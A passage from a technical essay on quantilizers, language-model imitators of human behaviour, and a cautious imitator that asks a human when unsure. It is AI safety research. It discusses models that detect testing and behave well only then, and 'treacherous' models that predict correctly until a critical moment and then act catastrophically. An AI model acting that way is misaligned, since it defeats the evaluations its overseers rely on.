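Suppose a tester establishes that m(A) is at most 10⁻⁹ on average over some mix of situations. A quantilizer with q = 10⁻³ will take an action in A at most once in a million tasks, as long as it uses the same imitator and meets the same mix of situations. This result doesn't cover harms outside A, and a high score for how human the imitator's average answer looks wouldn't limit them either.

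The tester also needs to recognize the actions in A reliably. Angell and colleagues used other language models as judges and note that these judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless plan in a million, the measured probability will be around 10⁻⁶ even if the true one is 10⁻⁹. Missed harms are worse, because if the judge never flags some kind of harmful plan, those plans add nothing to the estimate, however common they are, and the quantilizer might rank one of them first.

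The average can also be low even when one situation is dangerous. Suppose the imitator gives A a probability of 10⁻³ in one situation in a million and zero in all others. The average is 10⁻⁹, so the imitator passes. But if the actions in A rank highest in that one situation, a quantilizer with q = 10⁻³ will choose one of them every time the situation occurs. If the situation becomes a thousand times as common after deployment, the rate of catastrophes rises from one in a million tasks to one in a thousand.

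Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the chat models. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. If Phi-4 were the base distribution of a quantilizer with q = 10⁻³, the guarantee would limit the probability of a harmful answer to about 0.1% for the original wording but provide no limit for the worst rewording.

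A model might also look for signs that it is being tested and behave well only then. Wu and Hilton suggest testing such a model on a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in deployment. They add that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a harmless model couldn't meet it by accident.

But the broader the test distribution, the lower the limit has to be. If realistic deployment situations make up only a millionth of the distribution, an overall limit of 10⁻⁹ allows a probability of 10⁻³ in those situations. To guarantee 10⁻⁹ in those situations, the tester would have to show an overall probability of at most 10⁻¹⁵. Direct sampling would take three quadrillion runs, and the comparisons with known probabilities by Wu and Hilton and by Yang and colleagues went no lower than about 10⁻⁹.

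## Language models standing in for survey respondents and experiment participants

Chess models and driver models each imitate people in a single activity. A quantilizer meant for open-ended tasks needs an imitator that can read any description of a situation and give probabilities for what people would do, and language models are the obvious candidates. Social scientists and market researchers already ask language models to answer surveys and take part in experiments in place of people. Most of the evidence on how closely a general-purpose imitator matches h comes from comparing the models' responses with those of real people.

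### Simulating particular people

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five published experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 receives information about one participant and predicts that person's answers. The researchers withheld the answers it had to predict and dropped survey questions that the interview had already covered.

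| Source of the prediction | GSS answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude, given demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

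Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. By that measure, Claude reaches 92% of the human level when given the interview and survey answers, but always choosing the most common answer reaches 75%. The interview and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the human level, while demographics closed about a twentieth.

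The retest rate isn't a strict ceiling on a model's accuracy, either. If someone would answer yes 70% of the time and no 30% of the time, two of their answers agree only 58% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes is right 70% of the time. A model can therefore score higher by ignoring variation. The retest also bears on the earlier question of where a spread of human actions would come from, because it shows that a single person's answers vary. People changed about one answer in five within two weeks, although some may really have changed their minds.

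Other researchers build "digital twins", which are models given one person's earlier answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the Twin-2K-500 dataset, which covers 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the dataset's basic twins predict 71.7% of answers correctly, about 88% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers when retested, and reproduce about half of the behavioral effects tested. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports much weaker results. Across 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, twins' answers correlated with the real people's answers at only 0.20 on average, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than a model that knew nothing about the person.

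The choice of measure explains much of this disagreement. If 90% of people agree with a statement, a twin that always agrees is right 90% of the time but gives no information about who disagrees. Correlation measures only how well the twins' answers track differences between people. The new studies also covered subjects such as hiring algorithms and misinformation, for which a person's earlier answers may have been less useful. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), twins were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, even though they answered only the half of the questions on which the model's confidence exceeded 75%.

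Language models given only a person's demographics predict survey answers no better than simple statistics do. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models a person's age, sex, education and similar facts, then compared the models' predictions with a lookup table of the answers that people with those characteristics usually give. On American attitudes, the best models only matched the table. On questions about values from 63 countries, all four models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the statistical baseline.

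The models also exaggerated the importance of group identity. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one. An imitator with this fault could predict the population's average well but be badly wrong about each group in it.

### The right average and the wrong spread

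Suppose a promotion for instant noodles leads 40% of shoppers to buy one pack, 40% to buy three and 20% to buy seven. The last row below gives the earth mover's distance, the smallest average change in packs per shopper that would turn a model's distribution into the real one.

| Packs bought | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 100% | 30% |
| 7 | 20% | 0 | 20% |
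| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Distance from people | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Model A predicts the average exactly but leaves out 60% of the shoppers. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 that tried to sell as many packs as possible would choose seven packs if it drew on real people or Model B, but only three if it drew on Model A. Too little variation makes a quantilizer less useful, but it weakens the cost bound less, at least for a single decision. If there are K possible answers, people choose the most common one at least 1/K of the time, so a model that always gives that answer has a likelihood ratio of at most K. Here the ratio for three packs is 1/0.4 = 2.5, and these ratios multiply over many decisions.

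*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in an experiment on noodle promotions. In 2010, 52 Koreans in their twenties had stated what they would buy under each of 12 promotions. The data was never public, so the models probably hadn't trained on it. Ten models received the participants' profiles and answered the same questions. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average distance of 1.47 packs from the human distribution. Predicting the same overall human distribution for every promotion did better, at 0.64. Qwen3-VL-8B came closest to the human averages, but its distance was 1.81, worse than three models with less accurate averages.

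The overall distribution was a hard baseline to beat because the promotions changed people's purchases only modestly. For the choice of brand, which varied more, the best models beat every simple baseline. Asking a model to reason before it answered made its distributions less accurate. Moon and colleagues suggest that writing out a justification commits the model to one answer.

Park and colleagues measured eight distortions of this kind. The table shows four of them, and the correlations are average strengths, ignoring sign.

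| Measure | Claude, demographics | Claude, interview and survey | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Correlation between pairs of answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Even with the richest information, the simulated people were too alike, and their opinions were too strongly correlated. The lack of variety can remove unusual actions from an imitator's output, and the strong correlations can produce too many people who hold every opinion typical of their side. The lack of variety also partly explains the exaggerated effects, because researchers express effect sizes in standard deviations.

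### Scores for whole distributions

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, put 20 datasets, including surveys, moral dilemmas and gambling choices, into one format. Each test item has a multiple-choice question, a description of the people who answered it, and the share who chose each option. The score compares the model's total variation distance from people with that of a uniform guess u, which gives every option the same probability:

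score = 100 × (1 − TV(h, m)/TV(h, u)).

An exact match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. (In practice, the denominator is an average over each dataset, because it would be zero for a question on which people split evenly.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. If 90% of people choose one of two options, a model with a score of 40.8 would predict that about 66% do.

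These models date from 2025 or earlier. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, so current models may well do better. But the distortions Park and colleagues found in Claude Opus 5.5 suggest the problem remains.

Models did best on opinion surveys and worse on choices between actions. They often did worse than a uniform guess on questions about manipulativeness, belief in conspiracies, and how funny a joke is. The five best models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when asked for a specific group's answers instead of the whole population's. The drop was largest, at 9.9 points, for groups defined by how religious they are. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so the drop is probably smaller on typical questions.

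A model can match the population well overall while failing completely on subgroups. In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used several methods to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on an American opinion survey. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's answers and people's, averaged over questions and groups, and the correlation between the model's group differences and the real ones.

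| Method | Divergence | Correlation of group differences |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer distribution for every group | 0.007 | 0.00 |
| Training to match answer distributions | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| No training | 0.169 | 0.22 |
| Training for individual accuracy | 0.104 | 0.30 |
| Training for accuracy and group distributions | 0.068 | 0.33 |

The two methods with the best divergence scores were the worst at telling groups apart. This matters for a quantilizer whose designer asks for the plans of a particular kind of person, such as a careful engineer. An imitator that ignores the description and draws on the general population would score well on divergence but supply the wrong base distribution.

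An imitator also has to respond to wording as people do. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewordings known to sway people generally didn't sway models in the same way. Models can also react to changes that add no information. When Moon and colleagues gave the participants' profiles as structured data instead of sentences, the average divergence from people fell from 0.283 to 0.237. Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal such errors. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models gave very stable distributions from run to run, but most were far from the human proportions.

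Training on human answers can help, but it is hard to predict how far the improvement extends. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) found that trained models could match human distributions on new questions in the same field. On other subjects, their success depended on how closely the subject was related to the training topics, and some models lost other abilities, such as creativity.

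Studies also disagree about whether more capable models are better imitators. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's smaller models averaged 60.3 on its tests and the larger ones 56.5, the opposite of the trend on SimBench. The tasks probably explain the difference. More capable models may be less likely to reproduce the shortcuts people often take with passwords and privacy settings, while greater knowledge of the world usually helps on survey questions.

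### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, an attempt to train a general imitator of human choices. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The experiments cover gambling, memory, learning and planning, and contain 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The training loss was computed only on the words that recorded a participant's choice, so training amounted to behavioral cloning on laboratory tasks.

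They tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had left out. Its average loss was 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialized models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, against 56% for Llama. It also did better than Llama on experiments unlike those in its training:

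| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In these tests, Centaur predicted each choice after seeing everything the person had done so far. An imitator that acts has to continue from its own earlier choices, as the imitated drivers did. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, show how different these situations can be. In one of their tasks, a player chooses 100 times between two slot machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and these rates swap without warning after 50 rounds.

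Suppose a player uses the first machine for 50 rounds and then the second for 50. The player repeats the previous choice 98 times out of 99, so a model that repeats it with probability 98/99, whatever the payouts, predicts this player almost perfectly. But when the model plays by itself, it has only about a 10% chance of leaving the first machine within ten rounds of the swap.

Centaur had a milder version of this fault. It predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted less well to the swap than the simulated players it was compared with, and in some runs it never changed machines. Those players came from a standard mathematical model of learning, which limits what this test shows about people. Centaur also made many more errors than real people when it played a card-sorting task by itself, a task that wasn't in its training.

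Both teams tested Centaur on the horizon task, another slot-machine game, and came to different conclusions. Binz and colleagues found that it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't reproduce how people change their play when more rounds remain, or how their choices improve over time. Both findings can be right, because two players can earn the same total in different ways.

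Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, question whether Centaur understands its instructions or relies on statistical patterns in the text. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes a researcher who thinks Liu and Ding's tests shift the burden of proof, but notes that they covered only four tasks and that Centaur still did best when it had the full context. O'Grady (2025), reporting for *Science*, describes other critics' tests, in which Centaur recalled far more digits than a person could and gave superhuman reaction times.

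Centaur can still be useful within narrower limits. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur's simulated choices to look for theories that also hold for people. The task was similar to what Centaur was trained on, and each choice was independent of the earlier ones, so mistakes could not build up.

### Base models and assistants

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason and be helpful, and nearly everyone uses the resulting assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their further-trained versions on Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. In almost every direct comparison between the two versions of a Qwen, Llama or Olmo model, the base version gave the human responses a higher probability.

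The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. But the effect of instruction training grew over four successive generations of Qwen, from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, even though the base models kept improving. The analysis ruled out overconfidence in the most common answer as the only cause, because overconfidence alone would leave the assistants' top answer right as often as the base model's.

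SimBench seems to show the opposite: its best base model scored 15.9 and its best assistant 40.8. Part of the reason is how Hu and colleagues obtained the distributions. They used next-token probabilities for each option with base models, but asked assistants to write out the percentages (e.g. "Option A: 30%"). When they used token probabilities for the assistants too, the results were much worse. An assistant can correctly report that 30% of people would choose an option and still almost never choose it when answering the question itself.

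A quantilizer draws samples, so an assistant that forecasts well can still be a poor base distribution. A designer could have the assistant list possible actions with percentages and then draw from the list, but this would never produce an action the assistant left out. Stated percentages are also too coarse to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁵ from one of 10⁻⁹.

The mix of questions matters as well. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-trained versions and found that the training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The benefit shrank as people's answers became more varied, and disappeared when they were about as varied as a 76–24 split between two options. When answers varied more than that, the base models did better. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training objectives. Text prediction heavily penalizes a model for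 leaving out something people do, whereas reward training lets it drop most human answers with little penalty if the remaining ones earn a high reward.

Further training can make a model more like people. Centaur, which was made this way, did 0.28 standard deviations better than the model it started from on Psych-201 tasks it hadn't seen. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found that training on human responses made a model's answers harder to tell from people's, even in other subject areas, and that prompting helped less. But such training can also make a model's answers less varied. The smaller model that Park and colleagues trained on participants' answers was their most accurate on the GSS, but in the economic games it gave the same answer for nearly every participant.

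The Psych-201 study also found that telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results made almost no difference to its predictions, whereas interviews greatly improved predictions in Park and colleagues' study. The two studies gave models different information and had them predict different things. An interview about someone's life bears on their attitudes to religion or work, but not much on how they play a slot machine. Even the interviews didn't help with the economic games, where Claude's average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

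### Shoppers and conversations

A survey question calls for one answer, but a plan involves many steps. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) used records of 31,865 online shopping sessions with 230,965 actions, such as searches and clicks. Given the session so far, general-purpose models predicted the shopper's next action correctly 11.9% of the time. A small model trained on such sessions reached 17.3%. These figures are hard to compare with survey accuracy, because a web page offers far more possible actions than a survey question offers answers. There is also no retest for a shopping trip, so nobody knows how predictable a shopper is. The errors show that models that sound convincingly like shoppers may still act quite differently from them.

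Developers also use language models to play the users of an AI assistant, so they can test it without recruiting people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 out of 100 for how closely it resembled real users, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. Human annotators scored 92.7 when compared with one another. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports higher scores on a different index: 80.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 94.0 for a 9-billion-parameter model trained to imitate users. The small model's biggest advantages were in pacing and in how it revealed information over a conversation. Its training explains part of the difference between the two studies, but they also measure different features of a conversation, so its score of 94.0 doesn't mean it has passed the human level of 92.7.

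The measured gap can vary severalfold depending on which features are compared. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared users simulated by GPT-5.4 with real users who were asking for help with code. The simulated users resembled the real ones more closely in their raw conversations, where the KL divergence was about 0.06 in either direction, than in descriptions of what they were doing, where it was about 0.26.

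### High scores and rare actions

None of these scores limits the largest likelihood ratio. The earlier imitator, which gives a disastrous plan a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁹, would score 99.998 on SimBench on a question where a uniform guess has a total variation distance of 0.4 from people's answers. Its error on the measure used for Centaur would be far too small to show in the losses, which Binz and colleagues report to two decimal places.

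The tests would also be unlikely to include the plan. SimBench questions have at most 26 options, usually fewer than ten, and a survey offers only answers that its designers expect people to give. Samples of a thousand people are too small to show what one person in a billion would do. The economic games offer real choices, but each game limits how much harm a player can do.

A low score doesn't prove that the bound fails, either. If people choose each of five answers at least 5% of the time, an imitator that gives each answer 20% of the time scores zero, but its largest likelihood ratio is at most 4. A quantilizer using this imitator would do at most 4/q times the harm that people's answers to that question do.

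The direction of an error can matter more than its average size. In the study by Park and colleagues, interviews and surveys reduced every distortion except hyper-rationality, a tendency to choose what earns the most money more often than people do. A quantilizer's utility function could rank those choices highest. Suppose one person in 1,000 would break a promise to a business partner to keep all the profit, but an imitator does so 5% of the time. If that action ranks highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 would break the promise 2% of the time when drawing on real people and every time when drawing on the imitator.

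Assistant training may push some errors in the safer direction. When models do poorly on questionnaires about manipulativeness, it may be because they give manipulative answers less often than people do, and the likelihood-ratio condition allows a model to underestimate how often people give such answers. But Hu and colleagues found that models reproduce people's stated attitudes better than their choices, so a modest manipulativeness score on a questionnaire is weak evidence about what a model would do.

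## An imitator that asks the human when it is unsure

A language model that stands in for a survey respondent gives an answer even when its training data contains almost nothing on the question. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that can ask a person instead. It deliberately underestimates the probability that the human would take each action, so the probabilities sum to less than one. With the remaining probability, it asks the human to choose.

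Earlier theory mostly assumed that an imitator could start over after a mistake, like a driver who gets a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wanted guarantees that also hold when starting over is impossible, so their imitator learns while it acts, without any resets.

### The algorithm

Like the ideal Bayesian imitator in the theory behind the silent teacher, this imitator starts with a weighted list of possible models of the human. The designer also chooses a number α between 0 and 1. At each decision, the imitator goes through these steps:

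1. Rank the models by weight.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. These models form the top set.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
4. Add up these probabilities. If they come to 1 − θ, ask the human with probability θ.
5. If the human chose the action, update the weights by Bayes' rule, which favors the models that gave that action a higher probability.

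When models are ranked by weight, the nth model's weight can't exceed the average weight of the first n, so the top set has at most 1/α models. A smaller α keeps more models in the set, which makes the imitator more likely to ask the human.

Suppose an imitator of the office workers is left with three models, and α = 0.05. All three are in the top set.

| Measure | Model A (weight 60%) | Model B (30%) | Model C (10%) | Imitator |
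|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper with the meter | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Shut off the ventilation | 5% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Replace the old cooling unit | 15% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Negotiate a cheaper tariff | 30% | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| Turn off lights in empty rooms | 50% | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| Ask an employee | – | – | – | 16% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the three models and give tampering a probability of 0.1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 would then tamper with the meter every time. The cautious imitator never tampers, because two of its models rule it out.

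In step 5, the imitator's own actions don't change the weights, so any ruthless action it takes can't count as evidence that people are ruthless. After the office's first fire alarm, the imitator can act alone only to the extent that all the models in the top set agree about what employees do after an alarm. Otherwise it asks the human, and the answer lowers the weights of the models that were wrong.

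### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried the algorithm on an invented travel agency with three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, an employee decides whether it should have each of four features: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties, and a look that suits Instagram. For each client and feature, she says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the employee. A client quits if the recommendations become more than 100 times as likely under some wrong set of probabilities as under the right one. A client quits the first time a recommendation lacks a feature that client always wants.

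Over 20 runs with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the employee an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times in 32,768 steps, or on 1.5% of them, and no client ever quit. But on five-eighths of the steps no client needs a restaurant and every model predicts that the employee does nothing, so the imitator asked about roughly 4% of the recommendations.

One run shows how cautious the imitator was. By step 1,000, the employee had answered 44 questions about the second client. The leading model gave a 22% probability to one combination of features (a Michelin star and Instagram appeal, but neither of the other two). Other models in the top set gave it between 11% and 44%, and the imitator used the minimum, 11%. The model that gave 11% had about one four-millionth of the leading model's weight, but α = 10⁻¹⁴ was low enough to keep it in the top set. The minimums for all 16 combinations add up to 37%, so the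 imitator would still have asked about this client 63% of the time.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the starting weight of the correct model, the one that matches the human exactly. The probability that this model stays in the top set forever is at least

1 − α/w.

Suppose the human follows the correct model, which starts with weight w. The expected value of 1 divided by that model's weight then never rises above its starting value, 1/w. The model can leave the top set only if its weight falls below α, which would push the reciprocal of its weight above 1/α. The chance that this ever happens is at most (1/w)/(1/α), or α/w. With α = w/1000, the correct model therefore has at least a 99.9% chance of always staying in the top set.

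While the correct model is in the top set, the minimum can't be higher than the correct probability, so

m(a) ≤ h(a) for every action a.

The imitator's underestimates then add up to exactly θ, so the less often it needs to ask, the closer it is to the human.

The theorem on querying limits the sum of the cubes of θ over all time:

expected value of Σ θ³ ≤ s, where s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

and |A| is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, questions become rarer, but they may never stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for example, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and keep asking forever. In general, the expected number of questions in t steps is at most t^(2/3) × s^(1/3).

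The factor α⁻³ makes s enormous. Since α has to be smaller than w, s grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴, so halving the correct model's starting weight multiplies the limit by 16. If the travel agency's models all start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. A sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway, so the theorem doesn't explain the imitator's good performance there. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda don't know whether a better bound is possible.

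The last theorem bounds the probability of bad events. At each step, the imitator takes action a by itself with probability at most h(a), and the human takes it on request with probability θ × h(a). The action is therefore at most (1 + θ) times as likely as it would be if the human made every decision. Over many steps, a sequence of events can become more likely by up to the product of the (1 + θ) factors from each step.

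That product would be manageable if θ were always small, but the querying theorem limits θ only on average. A bad event might happen mainly in the rare histories where the imitator asks unusually often. Let p be the event's probability when the human makes all t decisions, and P its probability with the imitator, counting only cases where the correct model stays in the top set. The proof shows that

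P ≤ p × exp[(t²s/P)^(1/3)].

As p approaches zero, so does P, but the upper bound on P shrinks only polylogarithmically, roughly as t²s/(log 1/p)³. When p is very small, squaring it lowers the bound by a factor of about eight.

This inequality is far too weak to use. Suppose there are two possible actions, the correct model starts with 10% of the weight, α = 0.001, and the imitator makes 1,000 decisions. The inequality then rules out P = 1 only if p is below about 10⁻³⁴⁵⁶⁰⁰, so it gives no guarantee about a disaster that people would cause once in a billion occasions.

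### What underestimation does for a quantilizer

A quantilizer doesn't need that last theorem. If m(a) ≤ h(a) for every action, then

P(a) ≤ m(a)/q ≤ h(a)/q,

which is the bound a quantilizer would have if it drew on the real humans. The likelihood ratio R is at most 1, and no error term appears. For this to work, the quantilizer must use the imitator's probabilities as they are. Rescaling them to add up to 1 would raise them again, possibly above h.

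This also solves the error that is hard to detect in training. Suppose people choose the disastrous plan with probability 10⁻⁹, and the top set contains both the correct model and one that gives the plan 10⁻⁵. It might take a very long time to collect enough records to tell which model is right, but the imitator can use the lower probability, 10⁻⁹, without settling that. This disagreement alone makes it ask the human only about once in 100,000 decisions.

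Asking has a small effect on the bound. If the quantilizer asks with probability r, the human's choices add r times the ordinary human harm. There is also a chance of up to α/w that the correct model has left the top set. If no action costs more than C,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q + r) × expected cost of the humans + (α/w) × C.

Unlike the error term for total variation distance, the last term isn't divided by q. But if C is a catastrophe, α has to be far below w. Reducing α from w/100 to w/1,000,000 multiplies the theoretical limit on querying by a trillion.

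Suppose Model A is correct in the office example. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 that uses the last column of the table would shut off the ventilation 20% of the time, replace the cooling unit 50% of the time and negotiate a new tariff 30% of the time. Its expected saving is $21,000, compared with $25,000 when it draws on the real employees. It wouldn't ask for help, because the employees save only $9,000 on average, which ranks asking below negotiating a tariff.

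Cohen and colleagues prove the matching result for KL-regularized agents. If the correct model is in the top set, any policy P with KL(P‖m) ≤ b also has KL(P‖h) ≤ b, for every budget b. This follows because lowering the probabilities in the denominator can only increase the divergence. If people never take an action, m gives it a probability of zero, and no agent with a finite budget can take it.

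Asking the human when the imitator is unsure restores only the protection that the real human distribution would give, so an agent could still use its whole budget on a small fraction of cases.

The missing probability makes it harder to stay within the budget. If m adds up to 1 − θ, an agent that always acts by itself has a divergence of at least −log(1 − θ) at that decision. For the office imitator this is 0.17 nats, so a budget of 10 nats would run out after 57 such decisions. If the models disagree so completely that m is zero for every action, every way of acting has infinite divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, and preferably ask a human when it declines. Designers can give interrupted histories a utility of zero, so that the agent acts whenever its budget allows.

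Quantilizing over whole plans is more difficult because long plans need an imitator that hardly ever asks. If the imitator writes each word of a 1,000-word plan with at most its human probability, the whole plan also has at most its human probability, so the errors no longer multiply. But if the imitator asks for help with 1.5% of the words, as it did with the steps at the travel agency, it finishes only about one plan in 3.7 million by itself. Including plans that a human helped to write brings back a factor of up to 1.015¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.9 million. Drafting 1,000 such plans to pick the best would also take 15,000 questions.

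### What the guarantee assumes

All of this requires the correct model to be on the list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from that person. They think it plausible that if the closest model on the list rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too. That would help only if the closest model is accurate about that event. If every model on the list assigns the disastrous plan a probability of at least 10⁻⁵, the minimum across the models is also at least 10⁻⁵, and a quantilizer with q = 10⁻³ could again choose the plan 1% of the time.

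The designer also has to set α a few orders of magnitude below w without knowing w, and the paper offers no general method for estimating it. If the starting weights depend on program length, as in Solomonoff induction, w is astronomically small for any detailed model of a person. Letting the imitator watch the human for a while before it acts would help, because each human action can rule out many wrong models. But watching rules out few models if most of them make the same predictions for a long time.

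A human also has to be available to answer. A driver who makes five steering decisions a second can't wait for an answer, and even a 1.5% query rate would mean 45 questions in ten minutes. The theorem on bad events also assumes that the environment doesn't respond to who chose an action, and that the human acts the same way whether or not the imitator made the earlier decisions. But someone who answers only occasional questions may be less attentive than someone doing the whole job.

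Finally, nobody knows how to build the imitator at a useful scale. The algorithm has to track every model on the list, and Cohen and colleagues say that approximating this efficiently is an open question. So they tested the failure of ordinary imitation but not their remedy.

### The 2021 debate about treacherous models

The researchers announced their result in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Inner alignment means making sure a trained system pursues the goal its designers trained it for. Most work on it had been informal or semi-formal, according to *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), posted a few months later.

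The discussion was mostly about treacherous models, which predict the human correctly until some critical moment and then predict something catastrophic. The minimum rule protects against them as long as the correct model is in the top set. One commenter asked how many questions this protection requires, and gave a hard case. Suppose there are N equally weighted models, of which one is correct, and N decisions. At one decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single wrong model disagrees with all the rest. Following the majority would be right at every decision except the first kind, where it would be catastrophic. The imitator can't identify that decision in advance, so it has to ask at every one, which takes N = 1/w questions, where w is the correct model's weight. The commenter thought that w for a real human was probably below 2 to the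 power of −10¹⁴.

One of the paper's authors agreed that the number of questions could be that high and said the proven bound was even worse, but considered the example preposterous as a picture of the real world. A single observation, such as a paragraph of text, would probably rule out at least half of the models that outweigh the correct one. As long as observations keep doing this, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Once they stop, the remaining rivals would be models that can predict the human but deliberately don't, and the number of questions would depend on how much weight those models have relative to the correct one.

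Another commenter sketched an algorithm for this case. It assumes two possible actions and a human who always does the same thing in the same situation. Let δ be a lower limit on the correct model's weight, and ε an upper limit on the total weight of all treacherous models. The predictor chooses an action if the models that predict it outweigh the others by more than ε, because then the treacherous models can't have decided the outcome. It also chooses an action if all the remaining models agree, and otherwise it asks the human.

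At first, each answer eliminates about half the remaining weight, so about log₂(1/ε) questions reduce it to around ε. After that, each answer eliminates at least one model of weight δ or more, so at most about ε/δ more questions are needed. With δ = 2⁻⁵⁰ and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, the total is roughly 1,100 questions, whereas 1/δ is about 10¹⁵.

The first commenter accepted the argument but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would require about 10³⁰ questions. The participants didn't settle how large the ratio is. The sketch would also need changes before a quantilizer could use it, because its predictor returns only one action and a quantilizer needs several to choose from. The commenter who proposed the sketch thought that extending it to random behavior was mostly a technical problem, while the first commenter guessed that the number of questions could rise to (ε/δ)².

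Efficient training methods may also work with one hypothesis at a time, in which case keeping every rival could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ. In reply, the second commenter suggested finding rivals without listing them all, for example by training many networks from different starting points, or by training a second model to make the opposite prediction and comparing how easily it learns. Another worry was that waiting for an answer isn't always safe, since many AI systems might stop to ask at the same time.

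### Asking for help in practice

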